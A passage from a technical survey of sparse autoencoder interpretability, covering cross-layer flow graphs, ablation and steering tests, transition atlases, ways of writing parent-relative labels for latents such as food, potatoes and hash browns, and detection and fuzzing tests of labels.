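| 24 | Standard Model parameters | Theoretical physics and particle interactions |

At layers 7 and 17, the latent is closer to its match in the MLP output than to its predecessor in the residual stream. The cosines are 0.82 and 0.30 at layer 7, and 0.79 and 0.48 at layer 17. Laptev and colleagues interpret the path as a general theme of science and experiment, to which the layer 7 MLP adds measurement and data and the layer 17 MLP adds theory. At most layers in between, the latent has a large cosine with the previous residual stream and a small one with the MLP output, so it is mostly carried over from the layer before.

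They class both latents as processed. But by their own scheme, a latent with scores of 0.30 and 0.82 looks newly made, with little connection to the earlier part of the path. For some of their steering experiments, they ended a graph wherever the similarity to the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, which would stop this path at layer 17.

Without a similarity cut-off, the path always reaches layer 0, because there is always a nearest decoder direction in the previous layer. This probably explains why the path to a particle-physics latent starts at a latent about neglect in families.

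A latent's predecessor in a flow graph also need not be its parent. Judging by the labels, the path narrows to W and Z bosons at layer 11, moves to quarks at layer 12, and returns to experiments in general at layer 13. Text can discuss quarks without mentioning bosons, so the layer-11 latent cannot be the parent of the layer-12 one. The labels may exaggerate these changes, as the labels for the panic latent in GPT-2 did.

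Graphs can also suggest why steering a latent has odd effects. Chalnev and colleagues found that steering strongly with a London latent at layer 12 produced text about fashion and exhibitions. In its flow graph, the latents in earlier layers concern fashion, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London latent contains the meaning of its predecessors. The graph of a wedding latent similarly leads back to latents for official meetings and agreements. These explanations came after the effects were known, and London and fashion also occur together in ordinary text. Predicting an unexpected effect from a graph before steering would be a better test.

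### How far a path can be trusted

Laptev and colleagues match latents through a chain of short steps because meanings change too much to compare distant layers directly. But small changes of direction add up. If two steps each have a cosine of 0.9, the latents at the two ends may have a cosine as low as 0.62. With three such steps it may be as low as 0.22, and with four the two latents can be perpendicular. These are worst cases, in which every step turns the same way.

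*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* independently tested the cosine method as a baseline and found that chaining matches did not help. On GPT-2, a language model rated 66.2% of the method's matches between layers 5 and 6 as similar. From layer 5 to layer 11, it rated 20.0% of direct matches and 7.8% of chained matches as similar. From layer 0 to layer 11, the shares were 12.4% and 5.4%. On Gemma 2 2B, chained matches were also no better than direct ones over long spans.

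Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, only 20.4% of the cosine matches passed. But these dictionaries were trained on MLP outputs, not the residual stream. One MLP's output is not part of the next one's, so there is less reason to expect the two to share directions, and the low figure is weak evidence about paths through the stream.

### Do matched latents fire together?

Latents with matching directions need not fire together, as the test with shuffled encoder rows showed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports another extreme case, from a test where researchers could present one feature at a time. One latent had a cosine of 0.92 with a feature's direction but never fired in 500 samples containing that feature. Across all matches, cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically removing the latent affected its feature, so closer matches usually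 had more specific effects, with notable exceptions.

Laptev and colleagues checked co-activation on web pages, simple children's stories, mathematics and Python code. They took 250 samples of each and five random tokens per sample. For every active residual latent, they recorded which of its three closest matches were also active on that token. This gives eight groups, ranging from all three active to none active, and they call the last group "from nowhere".

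The cosine scores differed between the groups as expected. For example, latents that fired together with only their MLP match tended to have a high cosine with that match and a low one with the previous residual stream. Most of the differences were statistically significant, which shows that the groups differ on average but not how reliably a cosine predicts co-activation for a single latent.

The largest group of latents was "from nowhere". Laptev and colleagues suggest that some of these latents fire sporadically, or that the matching picked the wrong predecessor. Absorption and splitting could also contribute.

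The same latent can also belong to different groups on different tokens. A latent that fires with only its attention match on one token has a 0.45 probability of firing elsewhere with both its attention and residual matches. A graph built from weights has one set of links for each latent, so it cannot show this variation.

The mix of groups changes with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, most latents up to layer 5 have no active match or only a residual one. The mix is fairly stable in the middle layers. After layer 18, fewer latents fire with only their MLP match and more with only their residual match, which suggests that late layers create fewer new latents. The pattern was similar across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope collection of SAEs.

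Laptev and colleagues found few groups involving attention in Gemma but many in Llama Scope. They suspect that they did not train their own attention SAEs well enough, so a Gemma graph without attention links is only weak evidence that attention contributed nothing.

### Does removing the predecessor silence the target?

Two latents can fire together without one depending on the other, so Laptev and colleagues also intervened. They took 35 web texts, chose five tokens in each, and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, about 13,000 in all. For each sampled latent, they subtracted its predecessor's contribution (the predecessor's activation times its decoder direction) from the vector where the predecessor occurs. They then ran the rest of the layer and checked whether the sampled latent still fired.

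Removing the closest match silenced the target much more often than removing a random one of the five closest, although the success rate counted only cases in which the removed latent had been active. So the cosine ranking is informative even among latents that are all fairly similar to the target. When the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, removing all five closest matches did about as well as removing only the closest.

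Part of this result follows from simple addition. Suppose the target's encoder needs an input of at least 4 to fire and receives 10, and the predecessor in the previous residual stream has an activation of 10. If the cosine between the predecessor's direction and the target's encoder row is 0.9, removing the predecessor lowers the input to 1 and the target stops firing. If the cosine is 0.5, the input falls to 5 and the target still fires. This happens even if the layer's blocks do nothing. So when removing a residual predecessor silences the target, it mainly shows that the direction stayed in the stream, not that the layer computed the target from the predecessor.

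Removing one active predecessor weakened the target less when others were also active, and the target usually stopped firing only when all of them were removed. In many cases, with none of its matched predecessors active, the target was as likely to keep firing as to stop. Laptev and colleagues conclude that their method misses some causes, such as information that attention brings in from other tokens.

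The particle-physics path changes most at layers 7 and 17, which were not among the three layers tested. The general result makes it more plausible that the MLP latents at those layers matter, but a test that removed those latents would be better evidence.

### Steering along a path

If a flow graph identifies related latents at many layers, changing all of them should affect the model's text more than changing a few. To suppress physics, Laptev and colleagues started with ten latents on topics such as gravity, dark matter and quantum theory. They built flow graphs from these and kept the latents whose labels stayed relevant. They asked Gemma to continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for coherence and how much it discussed scientific concepts.

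Weakening latents at several layers suppressed the topic better than weakening the ten starting latents did, at the same level of coherence. The best results came from changing every selected latent up to a certain layer, and the outcome depended less on the strength of the change. Stronger changes worked best at earlier layers.

The experiments on promoting a topic started from four latents in layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion. Activating related latents across several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a small extra test on research methodology, steering worked best at layer 5, which contained none of the starting latents.

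These tests support the claim that the graphs find related latents, but they don't show that the links between the latents are correct, because the baseline used only the starting set. A set of the same size chosen by searching the labels, without a graph, might do as well. The suppression test also used only one prompt and one theme.

### Transitions that need two latents

A flow graph compares latents in pairs, so it can miss cases where a block produces a new latent only when a certain latent is already in the stream. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) therefore look for triples: a state latent in the stream before a layer, an update latent in the layer's MLP output, and a target latent in the stream after it. They call the list a transition atlas. They trained TopK SAEs with 33,024 latents to build their main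 atlas, which covers layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M.

First, they ran the model on 20 million tokens and stored the 64 most active latents per token from each dictionary. To measure the MLP's effect on a target's activation, they encoded the residual stream after layer 8 with and without the MLP's output and took the difference. On each token, they kept the triples with the largest product of this effect and the activations of the state and update latents. That left 199 million candidates, which they cut to 262,735 by requiring each triple to occur often enough.

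They then scored how much more the target fires when both latents are active than their separate effects would predict:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\text{std}(z_t)}$$

$z_t$ is the target's activation, and $s$ and $u$ mean that the state and update latents are active. Suppose the target averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.3 when the state latent is active, 0.4 when the update latent is active, and 2.0 when both are. The numerator is then 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the target's activation depended only on the update latent, the score would be zero or below whenever the state latent tends to be active along with the target.

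To test a triple, Droste and colleagues found tokens where both the state and the update were active, subtracted the update's contribution from the MLP output, and re-encoded the stream. They called the effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations, in either direction. They repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with public dictionaries, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

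| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines are between the target and the state, and between the target and the update. In most of Pythia's strong transitions, the state was nearly perpendicular to the target and the update was only moderately similar to it.

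A high cosine still usually indicated a strong effect. Of the 3,211 Pythia triples in which the update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) had strong effects, compared with about 14% of all other triples. But those 2,254 are only about 6% of the triples with strong effects, so cosine similarity finds few of the real transitions. In the transitions it does find, the MLP itself probably writes the target's direction into the stream, which is the newly made case in a flow graph.

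In Gemma, a list based on the state–target cosine included only 13.8% of the strong triples, but the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosine included 68.2%. Droste and colleagues call the Gemma result weaker for this reason, and because they did not test the whole atlas. They also caution that the failure of cosine similarity may depend on the model's size, the layer, the SAE type and how they filtered candidates. Neither atlas covers attention.

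### Reading the 88% figure

A flow graph would not necessarily miss 88% of its links, because it takes the nearest latent whatever its cosine, while Droste and colleagues apply a fixed cut-off. Laptev and colleagues kept MLP matches with cosines as low as 0.25 in the particle-physics graph and 0.15 in some steering experiments. However, a flow graph allows each target only one update per block, so if five MLP latents strongly affect a target, the graph contains at most one of them. It also looks only for similar directions, whereas some strong effects in the atlas may come from updates that suppress the target.

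The 38,125 figure also counts triples, and the ablation removes only the update. If one update latent silences a target on tokens where any of 20 different state latents is active, the atlas can contain 20 strong triples for a single link between update and target. The state may then have no effect on the target, which would also explain why its cosine with the target is often near zero. Showing that the state matters would require ablating it too, or measuring the update's effect on tokens where the state is inactive.

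In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed state latents and measured the effect on the update. The effect was strong for 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update. The MLP's latents therefore depend on what is in the residual stream before the layer, but the experiment did not test whether the state and the update act jointly on the target.

The definition of a strong effect is lenient for rare latents. Suppose a target fires with strength 1 on 0.1% of tokens. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.032, so the threshold of two standard deviations is about 0.063. If the target fires on every token where the state and update do, silencing it on 7% of those tokens counts as a strong effect. The median effect in the experiment on state latents was 40.6 standard deviations, which an on/off latent can reach only if it fires on at most about 0.06% of tokens.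 Reporting the share of the target's activation that disappears would make the effects easier to compare.

The way SAEs select latents can also enlarge effects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent's activation to zero and measured how the next layer's latents changed, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, the next SAE selected a different set of latents. Latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change on average. These latents' activations typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their encoder scores, because a latent that falls just outside the top k is set to zero. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such jump, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

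Some strong effects in the Pythia atlas may therefore come from a slight push on a target that was already close to being left out. The update's direction would then need only slight similarity to the target's. The SAE's activations do change in these cases, but the model's own vector may change very little.

### What an edge may be taken to mean

An edge based on decoder cosine similarity means that two latents add similar directions at different places in the model. The link at layer 7 of the particle-physics graph has a cosine of 0.82, which supports the hypothesis that the MLP latent wrote the direction that the residual latent represents. If both latents activated on the same tokens, this would be more credible, and removing the MLP latent on those tokens would test it. A missing edge is harder to interpret, because the atlas contains many strong effects between latents with low cosines.

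Researchers can also define edges by intervention from the start. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied questions where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. They raised one latent at a time and, in each affected layer, linked it to the five latents whose activations rose most on average. The links were much the same whether they used 10 examples or 200. They then steered only the latents with many incoming links up to a key layer, and the model followed the document more often than with methods that steer many latents at once. These edges show the effect of raising a latent, which may differ from its effect at ordinary strength.

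An edge in an attribution graph is a derivative that estimates how much a later latent's encoder score would change for a small change in an earlier latent's activation. Researchers using such a graph usually assume that the later SAE will keep selecting the same latents, but Li found this to be false in most cases when a latent is removed entirely. On one pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries, the predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and selecting latents again reduced the error to 0.121.

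Predicting latents better did not improve the prediction of behaviour. When Li decoded the predicted activations and put them back into the model, the corrected version was worse at predicting how much the model preferred the verb form that agrees with its subject. The latents that entered or left the selection added up to a larger change than the one in the model's own activations. An edge between two latents therefore depends partly on the dictionaries, even when an intervention confirms it, so whether the link matters to the model has to be measured on the model's output.

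## How can a child's label state how it narrows its parent?

Finding a parent latent and its child helps a reader only if their labels show how the two differ. A relative label names the parent's concept and then the condition that the child adds, as in "potatoes: hash browns". Most published labels come from a procedure that describes one latent at a time and does not require the label to state that condition.

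### Why labels written one at a time are too broad

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two labels for one latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a sentence to fit this label, about putting an HTML button inside a container, and the latent did not fire on it. The paper's own label names the programming language Dart, its core library and Flutter, a toolkit for building apps in Dart. A sentence written to fit that label produced an activation of 135.54, higher than the maximum of 80.589 stored on Neuronpedia for this latent.

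The broad label has roughly the right topic, since Dart is a programming language, but it leaves out the condition that separates this latent from others on the same topic. Latents for JavaScript or for web code in general could have the same label, so someone who searched the labels for "web development" couldn't tell the three apart.

He and colleagues took 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often latents with very different decoder directions had very similar labels. The rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.66% for Neuronpedia labels written by the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.74% for the labels He and colleagues produced. Using a better labelling model therefore helps, even when it describes each latent alone.

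But a low rate on this test is not quite the right target for parents and children. In wide dictionaries, a child's decoder direction is often nearly perpendicular to its parent's, so the test would treat the two as unrelated and could count a correct pair of similar labels, such as "potatoes" and "potatoes: hash browns", as a fault. The test also leaves out latents whose directions are close together, such as the eleven San Francisco latents, which are among the hardest to label distinctly.

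Labels come out broad partly because the explainer (the language model that writes the label) is given random texts for comparison. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated a latent most, along with random abstracts that did not activate it, and asked for the topics that only the first group contained. Comparing the two groups is useful, but random texts make the task too easy because they rarely contain even the parent's concept. If a parent is active in one passage in 1,000, ten random passages have only about a 1% chance of including one that activates it. The parent's label therefore usually separates the two groups as well as the child's would. For a latent that responds to "quotient" and "subgroup" in algebra, the label "mathematics" would be enough.

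He et al. address the problem by training the explainer. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a latent, and another model writes texts to fit each one. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces, and training favours high-scoring labels. This discourages labels that are too broad, but a label that is too narrow can still score well. If a latent for potatoes fires strongly on hash browns, "hash browns" would score as well as "potatoes", and the parent could end up with its child's label.

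### A procedure with contrast texts

The explainer needs to see texts where the parent or a sibling fires but the child does not, because a broad label would wrongly cover them. A limited search found no published method that supplies all of these texts and asks for a label relative to the parent, although one may exist. The procedure below therefore combines parts of several methods. Their developers tested these parts separately, so how well they work together is unknown.

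1. Find the child's parents and siblings by containment, with a lift condition, as Peng and colleagues do.
2. Label the parent first. Use texts from its whole range of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, because its strongest examples may all come from one child.
3. Collect four groups of texts, listed in the table below. They extend O'Neill and colleagues' comparison with non-activating texts by choosing those texts from the parent's and siblings' territory.
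4. Give the explainer the parent's label and the four groups. Ask for the parent's concept and a condition that holds for the child's texts but not for the parent-only or sibling texts.
5. Write new texts that meet the condition and others that narrowly fail it, measure the child's activation on both, and revise the label. This step comes from Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*.

The counts in the table come from the earlier example, where the parent fires on 1,000 tokens and the child fires on 200.

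| Group of texts | Tokens available | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent both active | 190 | A condition that some of the child's texts do not meet |
| Parent active, child not | 810 | A label as broad as the parent's |
| Sibling active, child not | Most of them are among the 810 | A label that fits several siblings |
| Child active, parent not | 10 | A parent concept that the child does not always have |

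The last group needs a separate search. It contains only 5% of the child's tokens, so a random sample of ten of them would miss it about 60% of the time.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why the texts should cover all activation strengths. They gave their explainer the five strongest passages and five random ones from the rest of the latent's activations, each in a 64-token window. The strongest passages were often nearly alike and led the explainer to describe a surface pattern instead of what the latent does in general. For a relative label, it is safer to sort each latent's activations into bands from weak to strong and take the same number of texts from each band in every group.

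The parent-only group should contain only passages in which the child fires on no token. Latents fire on single tokens, so a parent and child can fire on different words in the same passage. In a sentence about hash browns, the parent might fire on "potatoes" and the child on "browns". If that sentence enters the parent-only group because of "potatoes", the explainer will try to interpret a difference in position as a difference in meaning.

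A TopK SAE can also leave out a child that falls just short of the top k, so some parent-only passages may still be about the child's concept. Discarding passages in which the child's encoder score was close to the cut-off would remove most of these. The remaining parent-only passages should include some on which the parent fires as strongly as it does on the child's passages, because otherwise the condition in the child's label may describe only a strong case of the parent.

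Sometimes there is no condition to find, as with the two-valued property that an SAE for GPT-2 Small spread over at least ten latents. The explainer should be allowed to answer that it found none. Zhuo and colleagues let their explainer answer "Uninterpretable" and ask it to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. A relative label can still give the parent's concept, followed by "no clear condition".

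### What can go wrong when the explainer knows the parent

Giving the explainer the parent's label can mislead it. If the parent's label is wrong, every descendant inherits the mistake. A correct parent concept can also make a false label look plausible. He and colleagues show three labels that their explainer wrote for one latent at successive stages of training. The first was "HTML tags and their attributes". The second added a condition, the opening tag for a table footnote, and the third replaced that condition with the tags for superscript text. Texts written from the first two labels failed to activate the latent, while texts written from the third always activated it. All three labels had the right general concept, so the score depended on the condition. Comparing a child's label with one written without the parent's label would show how much the explainer relied on the parent's label.

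Containment can also lead the explainer to a false parent. A latent for "hereby" may fire almost entirely within legal documents, so the procedure would suggest the label "legal documents: the word 'hereby'". That label implies that the latent does not fire when "hereby" appears in a wedding vow. The corpus may contain too few such cases to check, so the last step is to write new ones. If the latent fires on the vow, its concept is the word itself, and legal documents are only where the word usually occurs.

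Testing a label on new texts can reveal a condition it lacks, as in an example from Han and colleagues. Their system starts with four candidate labels, based on the ten texts that activate a latent most. It then writes test texts for each candidate, runs them through the language model, and accepts, rejects or refines the candidate according to the measured activations. One latent, from layer 23 of Qwen3 4B, had a Neuronpedia label about English negative contractions with "n't". The latent did not fire on test texts with "won't" or "don't", and the final label covers only "can't". In relative form, the label would be "contractions with 'n't': 'can't'". The tests on "won't" and "don't" serve the same purpose as sibling texts, although the researchers did not look for sibling latents.

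### Can decoder directions supply the condition?

Another way to write labels uses no texts about the latent. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a latent when its decoder direction is added to the model's internal activations. When they add several directions at once, the description combines their meanings.

A possible shortcut for relative labels is to subtract the parent's component from the child's direction and have the model describe what is left. In the Gemini dictionary of width 2,048, the "ab" latent's direction mixes "ab" with some of "a", so the remainder would be close to "ab" alone.

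Training does not fix how much of the parent's direction a child's direction contains, so a label based on that direction could change with the dictionary even when the child's activations did not. A direction also shows what a latent adds to the reconstruction, which may differ from the condition under which it fires. Descriptions of directions are therefore more useful for checking labels based on texts than for replacing them.

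The results so far also suggest that narrow latents are harder to describe this way. Meng and colleagues measured how often a judge model found that their descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels. They used the nested Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, in which latents with low index numbers should tend to be more general. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, with the most training data, the descriptions agreed with the labels for 80.5% of the low-index latents tested but only 56.1% of latents sampled from the whole dictionary. Agreement was higher for the low-index latents in every model and layer they tested. Some of this gap may come from the reference labels, although both groups had to pass the same quality filter. Agreement also measures only whether the two labels match, so a description that correctly names the condition may count as a disagreement if Neuronpedia's label is too broad.

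### Food, potatoes, hash browns

In the widest Gemini dictionary, the lineage from food to potatoes to hash browns shows what contrast texts add to ordinary labels. Peng and colleagues generated the lineage's labels with Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and describe such labels as interpretations, not independent ground truth. The table gives some of their example texts for each latent.

| Latent | Example texts |
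|---|---|
| Food (10077) | "Food in England"; "Food and Magic"; "Culinary diplomacy" |
| Potatoes (36255) | "Potato Project"; "when is potato day"; "Jus de pomme de terre" |
| Hash browns / rösti (26485) | "how to oven cook hash browns"; "what is rosti potatoes" |
| Potato cultivars (98628) | "Golden Wonder potato"; "Umatilla Russet" |
| Mashed potatoes (94830) | "do mashed potatoes go bad?"; "how long can mashed potatoes last?" |
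| Baked potatoes (13508) | "how to check if baked potato done"; "Jacket potato" |
| Tater tots (38138) | "are tater tots bad for your diet?" |

The last five latents in the table appear under Potatoes. If the explainer has only the hash-brown texts and random ones to compare, the labels "food", "potatoes" and "cooked potato dishes" would all separate the two groups. Adding parent-only texts such as "when is potato day" rules out "food" and "potatoes", and adding texts about baked potatoes rules out "cooked potato dishes".

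Suppose a parent latent fires on potatoes and its child fires on hash browns and rösti. The child's examples fit the label "potatoes: grated and fried", but so do tater tots. If a sibling latent fires on texts about tater tots and the child does not, that label is too broad, and the child's label should name the dishes instead, as in "potatoes: hash browns and rösti". A sibling's texts can therefore be more useful for choosing a label than many further examples of the child.

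The label "Mashed potatoes" looks just as simple, but all five example texts for that latent are questions about how long mashed potatoes keep or whether they go bad. The condition could be "mashed", or it could be "mashed, and whether they are still good". It can't be storage alone if the latent doesn't fire on the baked-potato text about how long a baked potato keeps in the fridge. To decide between the other two, the explainer would need texts about mashed potatoes that have nothing to do with storage, such as a recipe. If the latent fires on the recipe, "potatoes: mashed" is correct, and the examples only reflect which questions about mashed potatoes are common in the corpus.

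A similar problem affects the latent labelled "McDonald's burgers", which appears under fast food. All five of its example texts are calorie listings for Quarter Pounders, so it may narrow both fast food and the hierarchy's latent for nutritional information. The displayed hierarchy cannot show this because its 32 links give each of its 33 latents at most one parent, though Peng and colleagues allow several parents in the full graph. If both links hold, a better label would be "fast food and nutrition figures: McDonald's burgers".

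The first step of the lineage, from Food to Potatoes, also needs checking. "Golden Wonder potato" and "Umatilla Russet" are crop varieties, and a text about growing them may not activate the Food latent. A link requires a corrected containment of only 0.70, so Food can be inactive on more than a quarter of the Potatoes texts. If those texts are mostly about farming, "food: potatoes" is too narrow a label for the Potatoes latent, and it should be "potatoes, as food or as a crop".

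Such gaps can grow along a lineage. Suppose that 80% of the hash-brown texts activate Potatoes and 80% of the Potatoes texts activate Food. If hash browns make up only a small part of the Potatoes texts, they could all fall among the 20% that don't activate Food, and the containment of hash browns in food could be zero. That is very unlikely for a dish, but for more abstract latents only counting can rule it out. A lineage can hold even if a direct link from Food to Hash browns would not qualify, so a relative label should name only the closest parent. A researcher would have to check each ancestor against the last latent before writing out the full path as "food: potatoes: hash browns".

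Relative labels are most useful when the child's name is unfamiliar to the reader. The music hierarchy in the same dictionary contains a latent labelled "Mahavishnu / John McLaughlin". A reader who has never heard of the band learns little from that label, but "jazz: the Mahavishnu Orchestra and John McLaughlin" gives both the field and the condition that narrows it.

### A label form for each relation

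A label of the form "parent's concept: condition" suits a child that narrows one parent. The table lists the main forms for other relations. Its last three rows use Laptev and colleagues' cases for matches between layers, with examples from the panic latent in GPT-2 and the particle-physics path in Gemma 2 2B.

| Relation | Form of the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same latent in another dictionary | Inherit the label | "words starting with 'a'", at widths 512 and 131,072 |
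| Child narrows one parent | Parent's concept, then the condition | "potatoes: hash browns and rösti" |
| Parent with absorbed exceptions | Concept, except the cases other latents cover | "words starting with S, except 'short'" |
| Child narrows two parents | Both concepts, then any further condition | "algebra and French: textbooks" |
| No parent | The concept alone, or a first part shared with siblings | "tokens starting with L: lower case" |
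| Active within another latent's texts but not a kind of it | Its own concept, with the other as a note | "the word 'hereby' (mostly in legal documents)" |
| Carried over from the previous layer | Inherit the label and add the layers | "the word 'panic' (layers 0 to 5)" |
| Processed by a block | Earlier concept, then the change and the block | "particle-physics experiments: gauge theory (MLP, layer 17)" |
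| Newly made by a block | New label, with the block | "particle-physics measurements (new at layer 7, MLP)" |

The simplest way to label a new latent is to copy the description of the most similar latent that already has one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does this only as a baseline, to check whether a trained explainer does more than recall labels from its training data. The rule copies a label even when the nearest latent is distant, so a new child could easily inherit its parent's or a sibling's label. Copying is safe only when the two latents' directions and activations both match closely.

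When a child closely matches its parent, inheriting the parent's label also removes differences that come only from labelling. For the panic latent in GPT-2, a single label based on texts from all six layers would avoid suggesting a change that the activations do not show.

A parent's label has to list its absorbed exceptions, and the list can get long. In the Gemini dictionary of width 2,048, the latent for words starting with "a" fires on all the words starting with "ah" but misses most of those starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". There are too many exceptions to list word by word, but the label "words starting with 'a', except many that start with 'ab', 'ap' or 'as'" is accurate and readable. The best way to find such exceptions is to collect texts that clearly have the parent's concept but do not activate the parent, then sort them by which other latents fire on them.

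Han and colleagues also write labels with exceptions, but theirs are words that a reader might mistake for cases of the concept because they share letters with it. A latent in Gemma 2 2B responds to code that locks a resource so that two parts of a program cannot use it at once. Their label adds that ordinary uses of "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" do not activate it. "Short", an absorbed exception, does start with S, so a user who searches for words starting with S through the S latent alone will miss it. For absorbed exceptions, the label should therefore also give the number of the latent that covers them.

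When a child has two parents, the procedure also needs texts on which both parents fire but the child does not. If there are hardly any, the child's concept is just the combination of its parents' concepts, as with "blue square", and the label needs no further condition. If there are many, the child probably has an additional condition. For example, a latent that fires on French algebra textbooks but not on French research papers in algebra has "textbooks" as its added condition.

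A latent without a parent may still have siblings. For example, the labels of the separate Gemma Scope latents for "l" and "L" should share a first part even though no latent corresponds to it. That part could be written with the method of O'Neill and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write one description of each feature family from its members' labels. GPT-4o then used the description to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The median F1 across families ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the field and the dictionary. They built the families only from latents whose labels predicted activations well, so results for ordinary latents would probably be worse. The description also inherits any faults in the labels, so if both labels are "technical terms", the family's description will be too.

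For matches between layers, a note such as "new at layer 7, MLP" is inferred from decoder directions, so it should remain a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. A later latent can also be broader than its match, in which case the earlier latent is the child, so activations, not layer order, have to determine which latent is narrower.

### Telling the explainer the layer

The same texts can support different labels for latents in different layers, so Zhuo and colleagues tell their explainer, GPT-5.5, where in the model each latent is. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three of its mixture-of-experts layers. To find out what the experts in layer 30 do, they had GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 sampled latents for each of the layer's 128 experts.

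The explainer receives ten example passages, the layer number, the number of layers in the model, and a list of tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. The list contains the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens from the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary.

Its instructions describe what to expect at each depth. Latents in early layers tend to respond to particular words, local syntax or formatting. Latents in middle layers tend to represent abstract things such as a style or a stage of reasoning, and latents in late layers tend to push the model towards particular next words. The researchers present this as a tiebreaker that stronger evidence from the texts or the token list should override.

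They also set how the explainer names latents that mainly affect the output. A latent that promotes a word or type of answer gets a label starting with "Say", such as "Say however" or "Say closing parenthesis". One that suppresses something gets "Don't Say", as in "Don't Say apology". Without this convention, a latent that fires just before the model writes "however" and one that fires on the word "however" could both get the label "however". Other rules encourage specific labels. The explainer has to write "European capitals" rather than "locations", for example, and may not use phrases ending in "-related". But the preferred length of two to six words leaves little room to state a parent's concept, a condition and exceptions.

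A condition can also describe which tokens the child promotes. "Apostrophes" fits all three of Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latents, but "apostrophes: Say s" fits only the one whose removal mainly lowers the prediction of a following "s". One of Bricken and colleagues' narrower latents for "the" could be labeled "'the' in mathematics: in algebra and topology, Say quotient". To write such labels, the explainer needs the parent's and siblings' token lists as well as the child's, because a word that all of them promote does not distinguish the child.

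A "Say" label based on the logit lens uses evidence from the latent's direction. The lens shows which tokens the latent would promote if that direction reached the output unchanged, but later layers can amplify, cancel or redirect it. Zhuo and colleagues warn in their instructions that the token lists can be noisy, especially in earlier layers. The apostrophe label has better support because it is based on an intervention.

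Telling the explainer which layer a latent comes from can distort comparisons between layers. The explainer may give different labels to two latents with nearly identical activations because it associates layer 4 with words and layer 30 with abstract ideas. The panic latent got different labels despite nearly identical activations even without any hint about depth. A researcher comparing such labels would see a change that the labelling process introduced. For latents that match across layers, it would be better to write the concept and condition from the texts alone and record the layer and any output effect separately.

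Labels for late layers probably need this separate record most. He and colleagues tested their explainer, which works from decoder directions, on five layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the two deepest, layers 29 and 37, its labels still scored above 80% for describing the inputs that activate a latent. Their score for describing the latent's effect on the model's output was lowest at layer 37, where "Say" labels should be most common.

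## How can one test that such a label is true?

To test a label, researchers usually give it to a language model, called the judge, and ask it to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. This catches labels that name the wrong topic. In its standard form, the test does not catch a child latent that has its parent's label, and it does not measure how the latent affects the output of the model being studied.

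### Detection and fuzzing

In the older method, simulation, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced yes-or-no tests that need less compute. They argue that knowing when a latent fires matters more than knowing how strongly, because SAE latents are off on nearly all text.

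In detection, the judge receives the label and five short passages in random order. It answers 1 for each passage on which it expects the latent to fire and 0 for the others. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. The latent fires on the marked tokens in some passages but not in others. The judge does not receive the activations in either test. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 50%.

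Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages that activate its latent (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that do not. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents in Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to the wrong latents scored 0.51 on both.

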